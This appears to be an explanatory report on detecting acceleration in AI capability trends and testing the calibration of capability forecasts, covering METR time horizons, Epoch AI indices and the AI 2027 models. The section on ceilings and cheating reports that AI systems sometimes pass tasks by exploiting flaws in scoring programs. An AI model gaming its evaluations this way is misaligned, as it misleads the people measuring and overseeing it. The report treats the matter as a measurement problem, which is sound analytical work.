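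The same improvement can therefore look large on one benchmark and small on another. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts that scores would rise from 18 to 84 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, but only from 83 to 93 percent on one with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

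The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. The frontier, meaning models that were the best yet at release, rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force progress to be steady.

### The simulated history

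The experiment has six steps. The numbers are example values from the paper's appendix.

1. Draw a straight line for capability from 2020 to 2030, with a bend at the start of 2027 where the slope doubles.
2. Place 600 models at random dates and give each the capability on the line, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
3. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original pace throughout.
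4. Choose a random quarter of the benchmarks for each model, calculate its scores from the formula, and discard scores below 5 or above 95 percent.
5. Estimate the capabilities again from the scores alone.
6. Fit two connected straight lines to the frontier models, with the bend wherever the fit is best. Report an acceleration if the second slope divided by the first exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise and a doubling of pace that affected all models, the method detected the change within two to three months. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. This agrees with a simple calculation. The standard error of the new slope shrinks in proportion to time after the change to the power of 1.5, because more models come out and they cover a longer period. Eight times as much noise should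 therefore require a wait 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long.

Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only some did, but the share of models that accelerated in the second case is 25 percent in the paper's main text and 10 percent in its appendix. With 60 new models a year, three months would bring about four accelerating models at 25 percent and one or two at 10 percent, so the difference matters to anyone who expects a single company to pull ahead. The acceleration factors also differ, with 2, 4 and 8 listed in the main text and 2.5 and 5 in the appendix.

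Ho and colleagues also simulated histories without acceleration. The method still reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. They therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short summary of the paper for general readers, mentions the two to three months but not the false alarms.

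The false alarms may also make detection look faster than it is, because some early alarms would have occurred without the acceleration. This might help explain why the size of the acceleration hardly affected detection time, which surprised Ho and colleagues. By the calculation above, an eightfold acceleration should show up almost four times sooner than a doubling.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has recently accelerated, and the method then reports an acceleration. Assume, generously, that it never misses a real one. Among 1,000 such situations, 200 would have a real acceleration and all 200 would produce an alarm. Of the other 800, 38 percent, or 304, would produce a false one. The probability that the alarm is real is

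200 / (200 + 304) = 40 percent

The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs and for the lowest and highest false-alarm rates.

| Probability before the alarm | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 88% | 72% | 65% |

The absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm. If the method detected 80 percent of real accelerations, an alarm would raise the analyst's probability of an acceleration from 20 percent to only 34 percent, but the absence of one would lower it to 7 percent.

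A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real accelerations. Simulated data are well suited to measuring this trade-off. An experimenter could raise the threshold until only 5 percent of histories without an acceleration set off an alarm, and then measure the detection time again. Until someone does this, the estimate of two to three months applies to a detector that most users would find too prone to false alarms. Ho and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and suggest using methods from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as they arrive.

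### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also applied the method to real scores from 2023 onwards. It put the bend in April 2024, although the caption of the paper's chart says March. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 afterwards. This was a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the threshold of 2 for an alarm. When they included older, sparser data, the acceleration was about 1.7-fold and began in mid-2024.

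Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with data up to December 2025. It estimated that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, with the change on 8 April 2024. Only 17 models were on the frontier, so the 90 percent intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the acceleration and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The published AIC values imply, by an F-test, that a bend would improve the fit this much only about 3 percent of the time if progress had been constant. That is much stronger evidence than an alarm from the ratio rule. However, the test assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, which is doubtful for a series of record-breaking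 models, and it accounts only roughly for the search over thousands of possible dates for the bend. Simulating constant progress with 17 frontier models would give a more reliable figure.

The acceleration seems to predate the release of reasoning models, to which many people attribute it. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's bend. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same timing problem for time horizons, another measure of progress, where the faster trend appears to start in February or March 2024.

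The assumed shape of the trend may explain the early date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures. Reasoning models were better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast. Two connected lines can't represent that initial jump, so they have to bend before the jump to reach the higher line.

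In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the line for other models by 6. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines meet seven months earlier, in February 2024. So if reasoning models arrived in September with both a jump and a faster pace, a fit that allows a bend but no jump would be expected to place the bend in early 2024.

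The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are easy to train models on because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

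### A jump or a faster pace

The difference between a jump and a faster pace came up again in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the ECI. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

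Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its Mythos model was a one-time jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A one-time jump can easily look like faster progress in a short record. Suppose models improve by 14 points a year throughout, except for one jump of 5 points halfway through the last year. A straight line fitted to that year will rise by 21.5 points, as if progress had become about 1.5 times as fast. If the usual pace then resumes, the apparent acceleration will fade as new models come out. Extrapolating the steeper line would therefore have forecast too much progress.

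According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the full analysis.

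### Warnings that come too late

A method can also fail by missing an important change. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated tests of whether AI systems had reached a dangerous level of ability, to examine how much a tight budget would delay the warning.

The length of task that the simulated systems can complete doubles every seven months. An evaluator tests them every three months from 2025 to 2030. With a full budget, the tests range from tasks the current system completes 90 percent of the time to tasks it completes 10 percent of the time. The danger threshold is a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

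Bova estimated from real evaluations that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run, so the longest tasks take most of the money. If a set contains one task each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the 64-hour task accounts for just over half the cost. Bova assumed that evaluators on a tight budget would drop the longest tasks first.

He then compared two ways of reading the results. The first fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and finds the length at which success is 50 percent. It gave warnings on time even after large budget cuts. The second, which Bova considers close to usual practice, adds up the success rates with more weight on harder tasks. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, the warning came late or, in some runs, not at all.

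A weighted score can fail completely when the evaluator can't run the hardest levels. Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty, with weights from 1 to 10, and the alarm is set at a score of 40. A perfect system scores 55. If the evaluator lacks the resources to run levels 9 and 10, a perfect system scores only 36, so no system can set off the alarm.

As in an identical-twin experiment, though, the test favors the curve. Bova generated the successes and failures from a curve of the same S shape and kept its steepness constant, although he had found that steepness varied considerably between real systems. Results on easy tasks therefore showed exactly how success would decline on the missing hard tasks. If real systems did much better or worse on very long tasks than the curve implies, the fitted curve could give a late warning too, or a false one.

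The assumed doubling time also affects how dangerous a delay would be. Over a one-year delay, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubled every four months, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for the period after the 2024 acceleration.

### Looking for jolts

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) looked for a more extreme pattern than a single change of pace. He proposed that AI capabilities might be "jolting", meaning that their acceleration is increasing, so the third derivative of capability with respect to time is positive.

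To test whether such growth is detectable, he simulated three kinds of series: exponential growth, S-shaped growth that levels off, and jolting growth. His detector smooths each series, estimates its derivatives, and combines several features, such as how long a suspected jolt lasts.

| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

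If the probability of a jolt were 20 percent beforehand, an alarm at high noise would raise it to 59 percent. Orban's rates aren't comparable with those of Ho and colleagues, because Orban's detector received the simulated performance series directly, while their method first had to infer capability from incomplete benchmark scores.

The definition is also too broad. Orban presents a positive third derivative as a sign of growth faster than exponential, but exponential growth, e^(*kt*), has a third derivative of *k*³e^(*kt*), which is always positive. An S-shaped curve has a positive third derivative below 21 percent of its maximum and again above 79 percent, so a benchmark score levelling off near 100 percent would count as jolting. The paper also gives a measure that multiplies the third derivative by capability and divides by the product of the first two derivatives. This equals exactly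 1 for exponential growth, so requiring a value above 1 would be a more sensible criterion.

Real data would be much harder to use, because each differentiation magnifies noise. Suppose an analyst has one capability estimate per quarter, each with an independent error of 1 ECI point. The simplest estimate of the third derivative, calculated from four successive values, would have a standard error of about 286 points per year cubed. Smoothing reduces this error, but it can also flatten a real jolt. Orban acknowledges that he had no suitable real series and that the simulations don't show whether AI progress is jolting.

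### Changes that nobody simulated

Ho and colleagues' experiment shows that their method can recover a sudden, lasting change of pace when capability otherwise follows a straight line and the benchmark formula is correct. They did not test it on gradual changes. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 8 to 16 points a year over four years. The best-fitting pair of connected lines has slopes of 10 and 14 and bends after two years, although the pace did not jump then. The pace has doubled, but the method would estimate an acceleration of 1.4 times and would not flag it. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that real accelerations may be more continuous and would need other methods.

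The simulated benchmarks are also simpler than real ones because a single capability determines all of a simulated model's scores, apart from noise, whereas real models have different strengths. In the real data, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one for identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did the opposite. If developers shifted their effort towards programming and the index contained many programming benchmarks, the index could accelerate without a similar change in other abilities.

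Developers might also train models specifically to do well on well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this in the real data by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison gives little information about changes over time, such as developers starting to train for benchmarks more heavily in a particular year. A simulation could include such a change by raising scores on the reported benchmarks from a certain date without changing the trend in true capability.

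A harder test would mix such histories with others that show constant progress, a single jump, gradual acceleration or a sudden bend, without telling the analyst which is which. For each kind of history, the experimenter could count the alarms and measure the gap between the fitted line and the simulated capability a year later. Two histories with the same slope ratio today can lead to very different forecasts.

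## Testing whether forecasts of AI capabilities are calibrated

An analyst who detects a faster trend still has to predict how far it will go. Many forecasts extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which introduced the measure, usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate. A testbed could measure how often forecasters' prediction intervals contain the true value.

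### How the test would work

A complete test would have six steps:

1. Choose the possible worlds, such as steady exponential growth, a sudden change of pace, levelling off, and growth faster than exponential, and decide how often each occurs.
2. Generate histories of the time horizon in each world.
3. Simulate the release of AI models and the tasks that evaluators give them, with realistic errors.
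4. Cut each history off at "today" and show the forecasting methods only the measured results.
5. Have each method state a probability distribution for the horizon at several later dates.
6. Record the coverage of the intervals and the CRPS at each lead time, separately for each kind of world.

The full sequence is a proposal, although researchers have carried out parts of it. Ho and colleagues worked through the first four steps for steady growth and sudden acceleration, but they measured how soon a method detected the change, not how well it forecast. Bova and Orban also simulated capability trends to test warnings and alarms. Epoch AI has scored forecasts on real data at several lead times, but it scored only their central values.

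### One forecaster in four worlds

Suppose the time horizon has so far doubled every seven months. A forecaster extends that trend and expects 12/7 ≈ 1.71 doublings over the next year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Her 80 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 2.36 doublings, which is growth by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1. For simplicity, she uses the same standard deviation for a forecast three years ahead.

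The table shows how she would do in four worlds. In one, the trend holds. In another, the doubling time drops to four months just after she makes her forecast. In a third, the horizon levels off along an S-shaped curve and is now halfway to its ceiling. In the last, the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Outcomes scatter around the growth shown with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The CRPS is also in doublings.

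| World | Growth after 1 year | Coverage at 1 year | CRPS at 1 year | Growth after 3 years | Coverage at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 1.7 doublings | 80% | 0.28 | 5.1 doublings | 80% |
| Doubling time drops to 4 months | 3.0 doublings | 10% | 1.02 | 9.0 doublings | 0% |
| Levels off | 0.9 doublings | 34% | 0.64 | 1.0 doubling | 0% |
| Faster than exponential | 1.8 doublings | 80% | 0.28 | 6.9 doublings | 2% |

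If the trend holds in half of the simulated worlds and the doubling time drops to four months in the other half, the forecaster's measured coverage at one year will be about 45 percent. With equal shares of all four kinds of world, it will be 51 percent. An experimenter who includes only steady and faster-than-exponential growth will find 80 percent and call her well calibrated, unless he also checks coverage at three years, which will be 41 percent. The forecaster uses the same method in every case, so her measured calibration depends on the mix of worlds the experimenter chose.

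The mix of worlds can also change which forecaster looks better. Suppose a rival gives equal probability to a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. His one-year interval runs from 1.29 to 3.42 doublings. In both of those worlds, it covers 80 percent of outcomes and his CRPS is 0.47, so he beats her on average only if more than a quarter of the worlds speed up. In the world that levels off, his interval covers only 20 percent of outcomes, compared with 34 percent for hers, because he moved it up to allow for acceleration.

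The experimenter should publish the results for each kind of simulated world, so that readers can apply their own weights. She should also avoid drawing the worlds from the forecaster's own model, because the forecasts would then automatically have good coverage, as in simulation-based calibration.

### The case for an exponential

Forecasters have to set the shares of the different worlds from evidence or judgement, and they disagree about what the evidence shows. In its original analysis, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon by release date and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The line accounted for 98 percent of the variation (R² = 0.98), and an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post about weaknesses in the data, argued that noise in the newest measurements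 does not overturn the case for an exponential trend, because that case rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets.

However, a high R² is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. If the pace of doubling had risen smoothly to twice its initial value over the record, a straight line through the logarithms would still have an R² of 0.99, assuming evenly spaced models and no noise. The high R² supports the undisputed point that horizons rose strongly throughout the period.

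### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and reached the opposite conclusion. METR had also tried such a curve, but its inflection point, after which growth slows, lay far in the future. In the new fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, already past.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared error in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, the longest horizons dominate the error. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 8 minutes instead of 4 adds only 16, despite being wrong by a factor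 of two. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both errors were measured on the same AI models used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

Their theoretical argument does not depend on that fit. They treat overall capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers later trained into it, each following its own S-curve. When one starts to level off, the other can be rising steeply, so the product may keep growing fast for years. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing fast until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, an exponential forecast assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Their fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for base models and June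 2026 for reasoning.

Later measurements count against the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated its time horizon at 214 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about seven hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The two-technology argument could still be right, because another technology or a later inflection point could explain this result. That flexibility also makes the argument hard to test until growth slows.

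### The case for growth faster than exponential

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, came with a model to forecast when AI would do an AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply than a person. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon for 80 percent success. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve, which started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

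In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the curve itself. All its doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings, the median arrival date was still only 2035. The model also gave no uncertainty to the 10 percent figure, although it strongly affects the result. Run backwards, the curve matched past horizons poorly.

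To show how little the data restrict the choice of curve, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves with three parameters each. They were almost indistinguishable over the METR record, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

In their reply, the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past. They traced the poor backward fit mainly to a coding mistake. Correcting it moved the median date nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved one forecaster's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The corrected superexponential curve matched the past much better, though the forecasters attributed this largely to luck, since they had not checked it before publication.

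The forecasters also defended their assumption that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. A time horizon measures tasks by how long people need for them. If an AI system eventually beats people at tasks of every length, there may be no length at which its success rate falls below 80 percent, so its horizon would be infinite. The horizon can only become infinite in finite time if it grows faster than exponentially at some stage. The forecasters added that long projects depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new ability than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They responded to the nanosecond test by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because in their forecast the speed of doubling depends on the level of capability rather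 than the date.

titotal doubts that longer tasks become easier in this way, partly because AI systems can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Even if the forecasters are right about the eventual shape, their argument doesn't determine when the curve starts to steepen. A horizon could grow exponentially from minutes to months and accelerate only afterwards.

The forecasters' next version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), still extends METR's trend, but it also accounts for limits on chips, investment and recruitment, which can slow progress, and for AI systems that help with research, which can speed it up. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values, some estimated from data and others chosen by intuition. Its median date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous version's, more because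 of changes to the model than because of new data. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and for factors missing from the model. His 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to 2085.

An interval that wide may be reasonable, but running many simulations does not make it calibrated. The runs show what follows from the forecasters' assumptions about the parameters. Testing those assumptions would require worlds from a different generator.

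*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis Jonas Moss published in February 2026, supports the view that the record cannot settle the dispute. Four curve shapes fitted METR's task data equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95 percent interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years of human work was June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve. Each interval accounts for uncertainty about the parameters of its own curve but not for the possibility that another curve is right. An experimenter therefore has good reason to include all four kinds of world, but has no data to determine what share each should have.

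### Noisy measurements from few tasks

The forecaster in the example knew that the horizon had doubled every seven months, which real forecasters have to infer from METR's estimates.

METR (2026) reports that its error bars have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for the newest models. If they are 95 percent intervals, a factor of two means a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, the same as in the example. That forecaster's interval therefore accounts only for the measurement error of a single new model. If the starting value had an independent error of the same size, her coverage would fall to 64 percent even in the world where the trend holds. The errors of different models are correlated because the models attempt the same tasks, so her coverage would fall by less than this.

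*How to game the METR plot* explains part of the noise. In 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. With 14 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The topics of these tasks are also public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without intending to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* illustrates the consequences with METR's intervals, which don't clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable.

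Running an AI system on the same task several times adds limited information, because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts at the same task were independent. A simulation that treats the attempts as independent would therefore overstate the precision of the horizon estimates. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR typically timed about four people on each task, but relied on an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the tasks.

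### When longer does not mean harder

To convert success rates into a time horizon, METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

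To test the curve on new tasks, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted success on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They used the Brier score, the logarithmic score and an "elementary" score that evaluates the time horizon itself. For the 50 percent horizon, the elementary score penalises a system's failures on tasks shorter than its horizon and its successes on longer ones. Any proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of such elementary scores at different success rates. Across 12 comparisons, which included three ways of weighting the tasks, their two models always scored better than METR's straight-line approach.

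Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same results. The test used held-out tasks rather than later AI systems, so it shows that the new curve is better at predicting success on the present tasks, but not that it is better at forecasting progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

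Their finding matters for the dispute over curve shapes because the horizon can speed up or slow down even when ability rises steadily, depending on how fast difficulty increases with task length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will follow the same straight line for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If difficulty barely rises from one-month to one-year tasks, as the AI 2027 forecasters suspect, steady progress would make the horizon grow faster than exponentially, while a steeper rise would make the same progress look like a slowdown. A testbed should include both possibilities by simulating a hidden ability that follows one curve and a conversion to human time that follows another.

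A forecast with excellent coverage on software tasks could still be useless for office work. METR's original tasks came mostly from software and research. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually.

### Ceilings, cheating and shared benchmarks

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Suppose the true horizons of five successive models are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. An evaluator who can't measure beyond 16 hours will record 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. Anyone who treats these values as exact will mistake steady exponential growth for a plateau. In a testbed, the forecaster should receive the last three readings as "at least 16 hours", while the experimenter scores the forecasts against the true values. METR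 can't score forecasts for real systems this way until it has longer tasks.

An AI system sometimes cheats, passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving eight honestly, cheating on six and failing six. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the estimated horizon is eight hours multiplied by the odds of success on these tasks.

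| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 70% | 18.7 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 10.7 hours |
| Count as failure | 40% | 5.3 hours |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 1.8 doublings, which is more than a year's expected growth if the doubling time is seven months. If systems cheat more as they become more capable, the choice of rule will also affect the measured trend. A forecaster should therefore state which rule her forecast assumes, and the experimenter should simulate cheating that becomes more or less common over time.

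Analysts often check one measure of progress against others, but these may share data. For example, Epoch AI's mathematics and general capabilities indices share FrontierMath and other tests. If the errors of three indices have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent indices. Simulated indices should therefore share some of their benchmarks. Otherwise, forecasters will score better on the testbed by treating repeated evidence as independent confirmation.

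### Backtests on real data

In a backtest, the analyst hides the latest part of the real record, forecasts it from the rest and compares the forecasts with what happened. This avoids having to choose simulated worlds.

To compare the eight curves described in the previous section, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, predicted all later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For its general index, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose the error within six months as its main measure. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases.

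The winning pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, benefited from hindsight. Nobody had released a reasoning model by June 2024, so a forecaster then would not have thought to separate the two groups. Several other accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The comparison used root-mean-square error, which depends only on the central forecast. Two forecasters who predict an index value of 160 get the same error, even if one gives a range of 158 to 162 and the other 140 to 180. Epoch AI's results therefore help choose a curve but don't show whether anyone's intervals are calibrated.

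*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Some methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or from the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on users' choices between pairs of answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models at each date, in percentage points.

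| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecasts came from the method that uses release date and Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. For January 2026, the method predicted that the best systems would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 66 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

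The backtest gives limited support for forecasts almost a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95 percent intervals for when systems would reach certain scores, but the backtest covered only the central forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified, they expected a score of 90 percent around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They calculated such intervals by refitting the curves to random resamples of the data, which accounts for uncertainty about which models are in the sample but not for a change in how developers build them. They warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious.

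A real outcome can also be a poor standard for scoring a forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score only 84 percent, below the forecast of 87 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could score close to the forecast without having the programming ability it was meant to predict.

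METR's later results provide a check of the seven-month trend. Starting from GPT-5's 214-minute horizon in August 2025, the forecaster in the example would have predicted a horizon of about seven hours by March 2026, with an 80 percent interval from 4.6 to 11.1 hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, well above this range. One miss does not prove that her intervals are too narrow, but we would expect such a miss if the doubling time had shortened to about four months.

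### Using both kinds of test

The real record is too short to measure coverage well. Seven years of data allow only seven non-overlapping one-year forecasts. Even if these were independent, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80 percent interval would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. With 10,000 simulated histories, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but only for the kinds of worlds the experimenter chose to simulate. Simulations can also include slowdowns that haven't happened, and the true horizon is known even above METR's ceiling. A backtest on the real record includes surprises that no modeller had to think of, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and the structural errors that come with them.

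The experimenter could use the backtest to check whether her simulated worlds are too easy to forecast. She would run it on each simulated history, with the same number of models and the same lead times, and compare the errors with those on real data. If a method's typical error is 0.2 doublings in the simulation and 0.8 on the METR record, the simulated histories are too smooth or their measurements too exact. Yu and colleagues similarly advise comparing the benefit of ocean data in a testbed with its benefit in real forecasts.

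Backtesting can rule out unrealistic simulated worlds, but it does little to determine what share of the simulations each remaining kind of world should make up. A world where capabilities grow steadily until 2027 and then stall may produce the same backtest errors up to today as one where growth continues or speeds up. The frequency of past breaks in the trend doesn't help much either, because the record covers only a few years and analysts still disagree about whether its clearest change, in 2024, was a jump, a faster pace or both.

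## When truth, forecast and judge depend on one another

If an experimenter builds a testbed in which trends grow steadily and then tests a forecaster who expects steady growth, she has largely decided the result before the test. This is a case of self-reference, in which a forecast and the truth or judge used to score it depend on each other. Self-reference also arises when forecasters or AI systems like those under test supply the truth, and when people change the outcome by acting on a forecast. These problems have different causes and need different remedies.

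### The inverse crime

In their textbook on wave scattering, Colton and Kress call it an "inverse crime" to produce artificial data with a model and then analyse the data with the same model, which tests a method on its own assumptions. The term comes from the study of inverse problems, in which mathematicians work back from effects to causes, for example from X-ray readings to the thickness of an object.

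Suppose an analyst assumes that each centimetre of a material adds 0.2 to the X-ray reading. She simulates a 10-centimetre object, gets a reading of 2.0, divides by 0.2 and recovers 10 centimetres. In reality, the material absorbs the lower-energy rays first, so each further centimetre adds less. If the true reading for a thickness of *x* is 0.2*x* − 0.004*x*², a real 10-centimetre object will give 1.6, and her method will put it at 8 centimetres. Simulating more objects won't reveal this error, because her simulation leaves out its cause. Adding random noise to the simulated readings won't reveal it either, because their average will still follow the wrong formula.

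The exercise still has some use. Like simulation-based calibration, it can reveal a mistake in the code.

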